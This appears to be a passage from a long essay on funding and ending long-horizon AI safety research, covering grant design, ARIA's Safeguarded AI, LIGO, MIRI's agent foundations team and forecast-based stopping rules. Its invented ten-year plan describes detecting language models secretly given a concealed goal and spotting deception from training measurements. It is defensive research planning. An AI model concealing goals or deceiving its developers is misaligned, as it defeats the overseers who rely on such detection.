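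Manso concludes that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-run success. He also finds that job security, timely feedback and a commitment to the long-term terms are essential. The commitment matters because a funder will be tempted to drop a team that has just failed, and a team that expects this will avoid risks from the start. Manso applied this to executive pay, where the tools include generous severance and share options that take years to vest. In laboratory experiments, subjects who were paid for later success and not penalised for early failure explored more than subjects on fixed wages or ordinary performance pay. The threat of termination weakened this effect.

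The model depends on someone being able to recognise success at the end. Researchers may argue for years over whether a theory of agents has succeeded. Without an agreed test, a team with ten years of secure funding could explore for the whole decade without anyone being able to say that it had failed.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The best-known evidence from real science compares two ways of funding biologists in the United States. In the 1990s, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private research charity, appointed investigators for five years at a time and let them change direction as they liked. It was lenient at the first review and phased out support gradually if it decided not to renew. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, mostly gave grants for a specified project, with shorter review cycles and little forgiveness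 for failure.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tracked the work of 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995, following them through 2006. Because HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, the economists compared them mainly with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, and also with 92 who held an NIH award for especially promising work, rather than with ordinary NIH grantees. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their record up to that point, gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the appointees, and compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointment.

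The study's preferred estimates imply that the HHMI programme raised the number of papers scientists published by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Their papers used newer keywords, and their topics changed more after they were appointed.

The HHMI appointees had more flops as well as more hits, as one would expect from people taking larger risks. If HHMI had simply picked people who were about to do great work, the appointees should have had more hits without more flops. But HHMI didn't assign the appointments at random. Its judges read proposals and talked to candidates, and they may have seen promise that a publication record doesn't show. Weighting can't correct for anything the economists couldn't measure.

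Even if the programme caused the whole difference, the study doesn't show which of its features a funder should copy, because HHMI investigators got longer terms, more freedom, good feedback, prestige and generous money all at once. Biology also differs from safety theory in relevant ways. A failed biology experiment is usually visible within a year or two, and a large community reads and cites whatever succeeds, whereas a researcher in agent foundations may have twenty readers.

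### How much grant length matters by itself

Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effect of a grant's terms in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023). They surveyed academic researchers about hypothetical grants, varying the size and length at random, and asked how each grant would affect their research strategy. The largest was worth $2 million, about ten times the funding that the median professor in the sample expected, and the longest ran for eight years.

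The length and size of a grant had little effect on the research strategies that survey respondents chose. The survey's most practical comparison copies an NIH award called MIRA, which runs about 30% longer than the standard grant and pays about 15% less. Switching from the standard grant to those terms changed the probability of choosing any given strategy by no more than one percentage point. Longer grants did make tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not professors without tenure. Respondents would also give up only a small amount of funding to get a longer grant.

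This does not necessarily contradict the HHMI study, because the two measured different things. A respondent imagining a long grant still has the same job, department and need to publish before the next application, whereas an HHMI investigator has several of those pressures lifted at once. People may also be bad at predicting what they would do with eight years of funding, since hardly any of them have had it.

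The result on tenure fits Manso's theory quite well. An eight-year grant doesn't remove the threat of termination for someone whose contract ends in two and a half years, which is roughly the average for the professors outside the tenure track in the survey. If a funder extends a grant from three years to ten but the researchers stay on short contracts, the extension will probably lead to very little extra exploration. The researchers also need job security, which depends on their employer.

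### Four kinds of organisation

A ten-year programme could be based in a university, an independent institute, a focused research organisation or a government programme. A *focused research organisation* is a nonprofit built like a start-up, with full-time staff, one defined technical goal and a planned end after roughly five years. One example is the organisation that develops Lean, the proof language that OpenAI used to check some of its mathematics.

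| Form | Security for staff | Who controls the direction | How easily a funder can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | High for tenured professors, low for everyone else | The professor, within the department's rules | Easy to stop the grants, impossible to stop the professor |
| Independent institute | As good as its reserves | The director and board | Harder, because the institute exists to continue |
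| Focused research organisation | Good until the planned end | A chief executive, towards a fixed goal | Easy, because closure is part of the plan |
| Government programme | Good for the length of each contract | A programme director | Easy for future calls, harder for signed contracts |

Universities offer the best security and train students, which is most of what a slow field needs. But a university can close a group for reasons unrelated to the group's research or funding. More money from a funder could not have prevented the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt collected his estimates. It opened in 2005 and closed in April 2024, after the philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising for several years.

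An independent institute avoids that problem but can change its priorities. In 2024 MIRI, for years the best-known home of agent foundations, made policy and public communication its priority and parted with its agent foundations researchers. This was a reasonable decision given how MIRI's leaders saw the situation, and a board should be free to make it. But it means that housing a research programme at an institute known for that research doesn't guarantee the programme will survive.

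Focused research organisations suit work where people already know what they want to build. Researchers in the first years of a theory programme don't know this yet, and an executive with a fixed goal may push them to settle on the wrong concepts to meet the schedule. Once the theory yields something that needs engineering, such as monitoring software, a separate focused research organisation could build it.

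A research programme can combine these forms. Senior theorists can keep university posts, an institute can employ the engineers and younger researchers, and a government programme can pay for one stage. Combining them raises administrative costs, but it prevents any single host from ending the whole programme.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and charities. The project began in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which works out at about £450,000 each.

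The programme's subject matter suits slow research. One featured award went to economists studying how to design incentives and information for AI systems, and another to physicists trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. When asked how they would weigh immediate impact against longer-term effects, the organisers said they favoured neither.

The Alignment Project's grant terms are poorly suited to a ten-year research programme. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if the institute funds them directly. A grant can pay a PhD student for work on the project but isn't meant to cover a whole PhD. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. If a team can't finish and has no valid reason, the funders may ask for part of the money back.

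Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, teams receive payment monthly in arrears, after reporting on their milestones, though one advance payment is possible in exceptional cases. Applicants need clearly defined objectives and expected outcomes, and "clear, tangible outputs". These conditions are normal for public money and protect taxpayers from paying for work that nobody does, but they are close to the opposite of what Manso recommends. A researcher who must report progress every month to get paid will choose milestones that are sure to show progress.

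Renewal is uncertain too. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first awards, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely that year, though AISI expected to run other academic grant schemes. A team with a twelve-month award that had planned to apply again would have had to look for other funding.

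AISI itself was still well funded. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that the government would invest another £120 million in it. Neither article gives the amount that will go to outside researchers. Even a well-funded host organisation can have a gap of a year or more in its grant scheme, which is long enough to lose a team.

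The Alignment Project is still a reasonable source of money for the first stage of a long programme, when a small team needs to find out whether an idea works. The team needs another funder for later stages, ideally one that agrees before the first stage begins what result it would want to see.

### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up to fund ambitious, high-risk research. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees of safety. One part would develop the theory and software for stating and checking these guarantees. A second, worth £18 million, would pay a nonprofit to do the machine learning. A third would apply the results in areas such as power grids and clinical trials.

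ARIA dropped the second part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop would probably arrive anyway. He had told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. One of them asked why they didn't end it at once, and the chief executive soon agreed to stop.

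ARIA stopped before it had signed a contract for the £18 million, which kept the cost down. But it had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, and those teams had put their plans on hold for a grant that ARIA then cancelled.

The £18 million, almost a third of the budget, went to the theory and software instead. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann calls this part a set of long-horizon technical bets. Faster AI progress therefore moved money towards the slowest work in the programme, because AI systems could not yet do that work themselves but agents had become good enough to use the tools if somebody built them. This differs from what people often assume, which is that shorter timelines favour short projects.

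Other parts of the programme moved to shorter timescales. ARIA cancelled a planned second call for applications to physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. According to the early December 2026 version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, teams can submit proposals at any time and ARIA reviews them every quarter. Funded teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks what they build. This schedule suits software that can be tested by attacking it, but it would make no sense for theory.

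ARIA handled existing commitments well. Teams already working on physical applications kept their funding until their projects were scheduled to end. When Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announcement confirmed that the theory and software teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. Researchers have some security if a programme honours the contracts it has signed, and the funder keeps plenty of control if it can still change future funding calls at short notice.

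The programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027, so it is still much shorter than ten years. Ammann expects the most important uses of its tools to come after it ends, from people who build on them. Those uses depend on someone maintaining the tools, but in May 2026 she listed how to look after the software once the programme is over as an open question, including who would maintain it and set its standards.

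### LIGO and a first phase that was not expected to succeed

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects gravitational waves, which are minute distortions of space from distant collisions of stars and black holes. Its founders proposed it to the US National Science Foundation in 1989 as two generations of detector. The first might detect a wave with luck, and the second, in the same buildings, probably would. The Foundation's board approved the project in 1990.

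LIGO's first detectors took data from 2002 to 2010 and found no gravitational waves. The collaboration did not treat this as a failure. Its central estimate in 2010 was that these detectors would see a merger of two neutron stars about once in fifty years, and that the upgraded detectors would see about forty a year. The upgraded detectors picked up their first signal, from two black holes, in September 2015.

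The programme survived for so long without a discovery because its first phase had a test of its own. The detectors had to reach a stated sensitivity, and by late 2005 they did. They could easily have failed, since the engineers had to control vibration, heat and laser noise better than anyone had on that scale. Reaching that sensitivity showed that the approach worked and that known improvements could close the remaining gap. The board had already approved the upgrade in 2004, so the team could design the second generation while the first was still running. The Foundation had also spent much of the original money on vacuum tubes and buildings that could house later detectors.

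For a theory programme, the equivalent of those buildings is mainly trained people, test models and good records, which the next phase will need regardless of what the first one finds. The equivalent of the sensitivity target is a result that the theory must deliver early, even though it won't make any AI system safer.

LIGO is too favourable a precedent for slow safety research in two respects. First, physicists were already nearly sure that gravitational waves existed, because general relativity predicted them and a pair of orbiting neutron stars was losing energy at the predicted rate. They knew what they were looking for and how sensitive the detector had to be, whereas researchers in agent foundations have no comparable target. Second, LIGO took twenty-five years from approval to discovery and cost over a billion dollars. A safety project that slow would have less than a 20% chance of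 finishing in time under the illustrative distribution.

### Milestones that test the central idea early

Most programmes contain one idea that everything else depends on, and the team usually believes in it too much to test it first. Suppose a theory needs three things to go right. The central idea has a 40% chance of being correct and costs £2 million to test. Extending it to large models has a 60% chance of working and costs £6 million. Building usable tools has a 95% chance and costs £10 million. The overall chance of success is 23% whatever the order. If the team tests the central idea first and stops at the first failure, it spends £6.8 million on average. If it builds the tools first and tests the idea last, it spends £16.8 million. In practice, teams often start with the tools because they already know how to build them.

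A milestone is worth having only if its result would change someone's mind. Suppose an idea has a 40% chance of being correct, and the milestone is to publish three papers in good venues. A team with a correct idea might manage this 90% of the time and a team with a wrong one 80%, so passing raises the chance that the idea is correct from 40% to 43%. With a test that a correct idea would pass 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%, passing raises the chance to 73% and failing lowers it to 14%.

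If researchers will lose their jobs when a milestone shows that their idea doesn't work, they will negotiate for a safer milestone, and the funder, who also wants to report success, may agree. The funder can avoid this by paying for the test instead of the result. A team that runs the agreed test properly and reports that its idea failed has met its obligation, and should be given enough time and money to try something else. Researchers can then propose a hard test without risking their jobs, and the funder can tolerate failure, as Manso recommends, while still checking the work during the ten years.

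The funder and the team should write down their assumptions about the world as well as about the research. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme depended on slower AI progress, on countries agreeing to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards, and on companies not making the riskiest AI openly available. ARIA came to think that the first and third assumptions were false and the second had become less likely. Because the reasoning in the original plan was fairly explicit, the directors could see which parts still made sense.

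### Results for year three, and people for year ten

The illustrative distribution gives about a 22% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years, so a ten-year programme should have something useful to release by then. A team can do better by asking at the start which by-products of its research others would want than by taking the usual approach of hoping that an early paper turns out to be useful. A theorist who needs precise definitions of deception to prove theorems could publish them in a form that testers can use. A team that needs hundreds of small trained networks for its own experiments could release them with full records of their training. These by-products should come from work the programme needs anyway, because building a separate product for year three would split the staff between two programmes.

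If each researcher has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, only about one in five will remain after ten years. Even with two founders, the chance that both will have left by then is nearly two in three. A plan that depends on its founder will therefore probably lose that person within the decade, whatever happens with AI.

Safeguarded AI changed directors about halfway through without much visible disruption, apparently because Ammann had helped run it since before it began. She knew the teams and the technical plan, which a deputy who had only read the documents would have needed months to learn. A long programme should have a second leader from the start, who takes full charge for a few months every couple of years while the first is still available to answer questions. The best person to start a programme may also not be the best one to expand it. LIGO changed its leadership more than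 once, including in 1994 during a management crisis, and came out stronger because the new director, Barry Barish, had run large physics projects before.

Good records help the next leader for the same reasons they help an AI system that might take over the research. In 1972 Rainer Weiss, one of LIGO's founders, wrote a report for his laboratory at MIT listing the sources of noise that a gravitational-wave detector would have to overcome and how to deal with each. People who joined the project decades later were still working through essentially the same list. Theorists can write a similar document listing everything that has to be true for their theory to help, with the current evidence on each point. They should also record why they made each major decision, so that a successor can tell whether the reason still holds.

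Ammann wants the software for Safeguarded AI to preserve abandoned branches and dead ends alongside successful proofs. A theory group could do the same cheaply by keeping a shared archive with dated versions. An organisation other than the host should hold at least one copy, since the host's servers may be shut down if it closes.

### Signs of a badly built programme

The most common fault in a ten-year plan, and the easiest to spot, is setting milestones that the team cannot fail to meet. "Develop a framework", "hold a workshop" and "make progress towards" all describe activities rather than results. A reviewer can ask the team what result at year two would convince them that the idea was wrong. If they answer that they would need more time, they will say the same at year four.

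A programme may be planned to last ten years while its younger staff, who do most of the research, are on eighteen-month contracts. They will spend the last six months of each contract applying for jobs and will choose topics that help those applications. Grants that look long can hide this, so the funder should ask for the staff contracts as well as the research plan.

Budgets that grow on a fixed schedule are another bad sign. If the team doubles to twelve people in year three whether or not the first test succeeds, all twelve will have careers that depend on an untested idea. It is also a bad sign if the team chose its own reviewers and they would gain from a favourable verdict. In a small field nearly every expert knows the applicants, so it may be worth paying someone from a neighbouring subject to spend two months learning enough to judge the work.

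A programme can have good reasons to change its goals. ARIA changed several of its goals and explained which of its expectations had turned out wrong. A programme is drifting when the team responds to every disappointing result by changing the goal to something it has already achieved.

### An invented ten-year plan for a theory of training

The plan below is an invented example that addresses a real problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory*, one of the research agendas for the Alignment Project, says that two training runs of the same network design can produce quite different results. One network memorises its examples while another learns the general rule, and some may learn to use tools harmlessly while others learn to deceive. The agenda asks whether a few measurable quantities, out of the billions of numbers inside a network, could predict how a training run will turn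 out.

The programme's central idea is that measurements taken during training can reveal problems like deception early enough for the developers to step in. It would study quantities such as the local learning coefficient, which roughly measures how complicated the network's solution is. If the idea is right, a company could learn that a model was becoming deceptive without having to catch it deceiving anyone.

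| Phase | Years | Staff | Staff costs per year | Computing and other costs per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the idea on small networks | 1–2 | 6 | £0.9m | £0.3m | £2.4m |
| Extend it to language models | 3–5 | 12 | £1.8m | £0.7m | £7.5m |
| Use it in full-scale training | 6–10 | 16 | £2.4m | £1.1m | £17.5m |
| Reserve for closing | | | | | £2.4m |

The whole plan costs about £30 million, slightly more than the first round of the Alignment Project. Staff costs are calculated at £150,000 per person, including overheads. The first six people are two senior theorists with university posts, two younger researchers, an engineer and a manager who also keeps the records. An independent institute employs everyone except the theorists, on five-year contracts. The reserve would pay the full team for a year if the programme closed, much like the severance pay Manso describes.

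The funder would probably spend much less, because promising security to six people is cheap and the expensive phases begin only if the idea is doing well. Suppose the idea has a 50% chance of passing its test at year two and, if it does, a 60% chance of passing the next one at year five. If it fails the first, the original six people get two more years at the same cost to try another approach. Allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives before each phase begins, expected spending is about £10 million, excluding the reserve and the cost of expanding a second approach that works.

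By year 2, the team has trained several hundred small networks on tasks where each network ends in one of two known ways. An outside group sets aside 200 that the team has never seen. The team must predict each outcome from the first third of training, before it shows in the network's behaviour. A simple method that uses only the network's scores gets 60% right, and the team passes if it gets at least 70%. A method no better than the simple one would pass by luck about once in 400 attempts, while a method with a true accuracy of 75% would pass about 96% of the time.

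The reviewer should see the dated predictions, the outside group's results, and a list of the quantities the team tried and dropped. The reviewer should be worried if the team changed the tasks late in the second year, or if it reports accuracy only on networks it trained itself. By this point the networks and their training records should be public. The team should also have a first answer to a question from AISI's agenda about what a developer needs to record during training so that investigators could later work out when a hidden goal appeared. A company could use that answer in year three even if the theory fails.

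In **year 5**, the team works with language models of several billion parameters that learn partly from rewards. This training is harder to study because the model's behaviour changes what it learns from next. Another group trains a set of models and secretly gives some of them a goal to conceal. The team must identify these models and roughly when in training the goal took hold, for at least one network design it hasn't studied before, because the designs of 2031 may be very different from those of 2026.

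A good result would also include at least one AI company or testing body using the method without the team's help. The reviewer should interview the second leader alone and ask them to explain the programme's weakest assumption. If only the founder can explain it, the succession plan has not prepared the second leader to take over. The reviewer should also check whether AI systems can now do most of the work planned for years six to ten. If they can, the final phase may need three people instead of sixteen.

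By year 10, the programme should have produced a theory that developers can use to predict, before they start an expensive training run, which choices of data, rewards and design make concealed goals more likely, along with a clear account of where those predictions fail. Another organisation should be maintaining the software, and perhaps twenty people who passed through the programme should be working elsewhere in the field. A reviewer can test the theory by using it to make predictions from the plans for several training runs that are about to begin, then checking those predictions when the runs finish.

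On these figures, the programme has an 85% chance of reaching its year-two results and a 12% chance (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.40) of passing both tests and reaching year ten before transformative AI arrives. A funder who is excited by the final theory but would see little use for the recording list, the public networks or a well-documented failure would be better off with a different programme.

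## Deciding when to stop long-horizon work

A ten-year programme can end early because a review finds that it has failed, or because several people each make a small, sensible change and nobody checks the combined effect.

### How slow research disappears without a decision

Suppose four funders each give £300,000 a year to a team of six theorists, whose salaries and computing cost £1.2 million. Forecasts of AI timelines shorten, and each funder cuts its grant by a third, assuming that the team will cope. The team now has £800,000, enough for four people. If the theory needs five people to cover all its parts, progress stops. At the next review, every funder sees a stalled team and has a good reason to withdraw the rest. The funders might all have preferred to keep six people, or to close the team at once and spend the whole £1.2 million on quicker work, but they have instead paid for a year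 or two of research by a team too small to succeed.

The team would have kept £1.1 million and probably survived if only one funder had cut its funding. But funders tend to cut at the same time because they read the same forecasts.

Long-horizon research can also shrink without anyone cutting it or arguing against it. In a hypothetical field of 100 people, 20 are theorists. The field grows by 21% a year, but all the new jobs are in testing and monitoring. Each year 15% of the theorists leave for ordinary reasons and nobody replaces them. After five years the field has about 259 people and nine of them are theorists, so theory's share has fallen from 20% to about 3%.

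Researchers who dislike the change may not say so. *What just happened?*, an essay about the alignment field, argues that people's wish to stay in existing networks of power and money often outweighs their openness to alternatives. The essay criticizes the field for clinging to a failed approach, so the same pressure can protect established work as well as push out unfashionable work.

Forecasts can reverse within months, as the AI Futures Project's did in early 2026, but rebuilding a team takes years. Suppose a funder closes a ten-year project just as it begins, changes its mind a year later, and needs three years to assemble an equally good team. The project then finishes in year fourteen instead of year ten. Under the illustrative distribution, its chance of finishing in time falls from 40% to about 30%.

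### MIRI's agent foundations team

MIRI's leaders had several reasons, not only shorter forecasts, for parting with the agent foundations team and its slow research in 2024.

MIRI made agent foundations its main subject in 2013, and in 2017 moved most of its effort to a different, more engineering-heavy set of ideas. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI went on supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for a better plan.

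By the end of 2023 they had settled on policy and public communication, having lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, which made them think even less time was left. They had also found politicians and the public much more willing to listen to warnings about extinction than they had assumed. That willingness would have favoured a move away from research even if their forecasts had stayed the same, because it made policy and communication work more valuable.

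Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023 about when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their forecasts were not especially short. The median was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one answer of 52. With a median of nine years and the same chance of arrival each year, a ten-year project needed to be about 1.9 times as valuable as a two-year one to be equally worth funding. This is slightly less than the 2.1 that the illustrative distribution gives for December 2026. MIRI's leaders may have expected AGI sooner than their staff did, but by the staff's forecasts a promising ten-year project was still worth funding.

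In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separate group that used MIRI's legal and financial administration but raised its own money. They decided against both. A staff member later explained that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though he himself was glad the research existed. MIRI continued to sponsor some other alignment research.

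Shorter forecasts probably contributed, but the leaders had reason to make the same decision without them, because they doubted the research and thought they had found something better to do.

One reader of the newsletter raised a good objection. MIRI now wanted governments to halt the development of advanced AI, and a halt is useful mainly because of what people do with the extra time. If the policy work succeeded, slow research would become more valuable because it would be much more likely to finish. A funder who pays for campaigns to delay AI therefore has a reason to keep some slow research going. That research doesn't have to be agent foundations, and MIRI's leaders could reasonably prefer a line of research they believed in.

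The way the team ended also took time away from research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), posted on LessWrong that August, team member Abram Demski wrote that much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone to the discussions that led to the decision, and later to applying for grants and jobs. By then he had been out of work for just over a month and had not found funding.

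After talking to the team, someone who had drafted an open letter against the decision came to think that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could set their own agendas and raise their own money. Others hoped that donors who disliked MIRI's politics might now support the research. But the new organisation didn't really form. Supporters set up a network called AFFINE, which applied for grants on behalf of several former members and received fairly small amounts. Researchers also kept applying separately.

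The research continued after the team closed. The 2025 survey by Arb Research lists recent work by Demski, Garrabrant and their former colleague Sam Eisenstat. It also quotes Demski, who had mostly seen collaborators drift apart during his decade in AI safety. But one spring, after a conversation with Garrabrant, he began to feel that he and his usual colleagues had arrived at "a shared space". Closing the team didn't end these relationships, though nobody can know what the group would have achieved with a shared employer and secure salaries.

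### Closures that had little to do with forecasts

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed two months before MIRI's team left, but the two events don't seem to be part of a single trend away from slow research. The institute blamed administrative obstacles, and the faculty's freeze had begun in 2020, before most of the recent shortening of forecasts. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

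Other programmes end when their leaders leave. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 with a four-year goal and dissolved it in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. Arb Research found no named successor in 2025.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was moving away from sparse autoencoders because they had done badly in tests of their usefulness for practical tasks. Researchers elsewhere could read the results and decide for themselves whether to stop, and many continued. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time staff work on sparse autoencoders and related methods, and lists 44 outputs from the year. A line of research that popular can survive losing a leading team, but a field of a few dozen people might not.

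It is harder to say why the same DeepMind team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards lightweight tools for immediate safety problems. Researchers would make this change if they had concluded that complete reverse-engineering didn't work, or if they thought it would take too long. The change alone doesn't show whether either reason would have been enough.

Some people stop because they have become more optimistic about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. In January, David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Someone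 who agrees with them should value a finished theory less regardless of when AI arrives, and might stop working on one even if they expected transformative AI in 2060.

### How the field divides its effort now

Ord suspects that people working on transformative AI already assume it will arrive early. A commenter on his essay sees nearly the opposite among people who study problems other than alignment. The commenter says that many of them are doing research that can help only if there are years to act on it, and that almost none of their reports discuss how to solve the problem if AI came soon. Both could be right, since Ord's worry applies best to technical safety and the commenter is describing other parts of the field.

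Arb Research gives rough estimates of the full-time staff working on most of about seventy lines of technical safety research. The table sums the low and high estimates for four groups.

| Group | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models through ordinary training | 500 | no upper figure |
| Interpretability (14 lines) | 384 | 934 |
| Evaluations and attacks on current models (12 lines) | 361 | no upper figure |
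| Theory (8 lines, excluding agent foundations itself) | 14 | 73 |

Theory has less than 6% of the people in the table, even with the high figure for theory and the low figures for everything else. The survey gives no staffing figure for agent foundations, but a few dozen more people wouldn't change the result much. This gives some support to Ord's suspicion, because theory contains most of the technical work that needs ten years or more.

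The figures in Arb Research's survey are weak evidence about time horizons. Interpretability includes some very slow projects, and the survey leaves out policy, so it misses long-term work on institutions. A small theory group may also be the right size if only a few people can do the work well. The figures don't show whether theory is shrinking either, because the survey's categories change each year. Its list grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, partly because the field grew and partly because the team searched harder.

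The totals are also less precise than they look. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and let the same people appear in several categories, so adding the categories counts some people more than once. It mostly found work that had already led to papers or blog posts, which probably makes early theory look smaller than it is. A commenter found that the entry for their own organisation listed three invented paper titles with working links, and a critique that didn't exist. The entry now lists the real papers, but a funder should check any entry that matters to a decision.

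Arb Research doesn't add up public funding. Funders could fill this gap with little effort by asking every applicant what year they expect someone to use their first result and what year they expect to finish. Publishing the totals would show whether the whole field was shifting toward the same time horizon, which no single funder can see from its own grants.

### Keeping the project and the forecast apart

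A reviewer of a slow project needs two numbers. The first is how many times more valuable the project would be than a quick alternative if both finished in time. The second is the break-even multiple, which depends only on the forecast and the time remaining. The reviewer should estimate the first number before looking at the latest forecast, because a pessimistic forecast can make the research itself seem worse than it is.

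Suppose the planner comes to expect transformative AI sooner. The probability that it has not arrived falls from 0.85 to 0.75 at two years and from 0.40 to 0.25 at ten years. The break-even multiple for a project that needs ten more years then rises from 2.1 (0.85/0.40) to 3.0 (0.75/0.25).

A project that would be worth 4 times as much as the quick alternative should continue, because its expected value is still a third higher. A project worth 2.5 times as much should now lose its funding, because the change in forecast took it from about 18% better than the quick alternative to about 17% worse. Neither project has changed, so the funder should tell the second team that the forecast was the reason. Another funder with a later forecast could then take over the project without suspecting that the research had failed.

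The ten years run from the date of the review. If a ten-year project is halfway through and on schedule, the reviewer should use the chance that transformative AI will not arrive within the next five years. After the same change in forecasts, that chance is about 0.50 and the break-even multiple is 1.5, so a project worth 2.5 times the quick alternative is well above the threshold for continuing. This calculation credits the project for the shorter remaining wait and ignores money already spent.

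### Averaging forecasts over time

A funder could average the last four quarterly forecasts to avoid closing projects because of a temporary change in the forecast. If the forecast falls as in the example and stays there, averaging makes the multiple rise gradually.

| Quarters at the new forecast | Average S(2) | Average S(10) | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.825 | 0.3625 | 2.3 |
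| 2 | 0.80 | 0.325 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.2875 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

The project worth 2.5 times the quick alternative now loses its funding in the third quarter unless the forecast recovers before then.

A serious objection to averaging old forecasts with new ones is that, if forecasters weigh evidence well, their newest forecast already accounts for everything behind the old ones, so averaging only gives new evidence too little weight. Averaging helps only when some of the change between forecasts is noise, for example because a group changed its model or published in a hurry. It would have been a poor response to METR's study of Anthropic, which gave forecasters a lot of new evidence at once.

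Funders can get most of the benefit by first averaging several forecasters' current views, which removes some noise without using old information. They can then act sooner on decisions that are easier to reverse. A funder can postpone hiring as soon as forecasts shorten, since it can resume the next quarter. It should wait another quarter before dismissing a team, unless the new evidence is so strong that waiting would be unlikely to change its mind.

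The same rule should apply when forecast timelines lengthen. A funder that waits two quarters before closing a project but restarts one after a single report of longer timelines will end up with more long-horizon research than its forecasts justify.

### The cost of switching and restarting

The break-even multiple assumes that somebody is ready to start the quick project. A funder can often find such people, but theorists who change fields may need a year to become useful, so a two-year quick project would take them three years. Under the shorter forecast, that project has about a 65% chance of finishing in time, which makes their multiple 0.65/0.25, or 2.6. If they would also be only 80% as good at the quick work as the people who usually do it, the multiple falls to 2.1.

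A funder can therefore be right to withdraw from a project while the researchers are right to continue. In the example, the funder compares 2.5 with 3.0 and gives the money to an experienced testing team, while the theorists compare 2.5 with 2.1 and look for another funder.

The funder also has to consider whether it might want the team back. Keeping two of the six theorists costs £400,000 a year, or £800,000 for two years. Suppose there is a 25% chance that forecasts lengthen in that time and the funder wants to restart a programme it would value at £20 million. With the two theorists still employed, rebuilding takes one year instead of three. A two-year delay costs about 13% of the programme's value, or £2.6 million, so keeping the two theorists saves £650,000 on average, which alone doesn't justify spending £800,000.

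The answer changes if the team might be impossible to replace. With a 30% chance that nobody could rebuild it, the expected saving rises to about £2 million. Funders should therefore pay to keep a small core when only a few people have the knowledge. If the methods are in textbooks and universities train new people every year, they can let the team go and hire again later.

### Agreeing on cuts and paying for an orderly close

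Funders who share a project can avoid cutting it by accident if they discuss their plans before acting. Each of the four funders in the first example could promise its £300,000 only if the total stays above £1 million. If enough of them agree, the team stays large enough to work. If not, they know immediately that they should close the project properly, and can do so with the remaining money.

An orderly close should start with the funder setting an end date. Staff who know funding will end in nine months can plan, while those who spend the nine months in meetings about whether it will end lose research time and gain no security. If six people each lose half their time for eight months, the team loses two person-years of work, worth £400,000 in this example. Six months' pay for the whole team would cost £600,000. Some job-hunting is unavoidable, but when a funder saves money by giving no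 notice, the lost research time offsets a good part of the saving.

In return for the closing grant, the team should finish any result that is nearly ready and write up what it tried, in the form it would use to hand the work to AI systems. It should also say why the project ended. A future researcher should try something else if the central test failed, but if the project ended because its funder expected AI by 2030, they should check whether that still seems likely.

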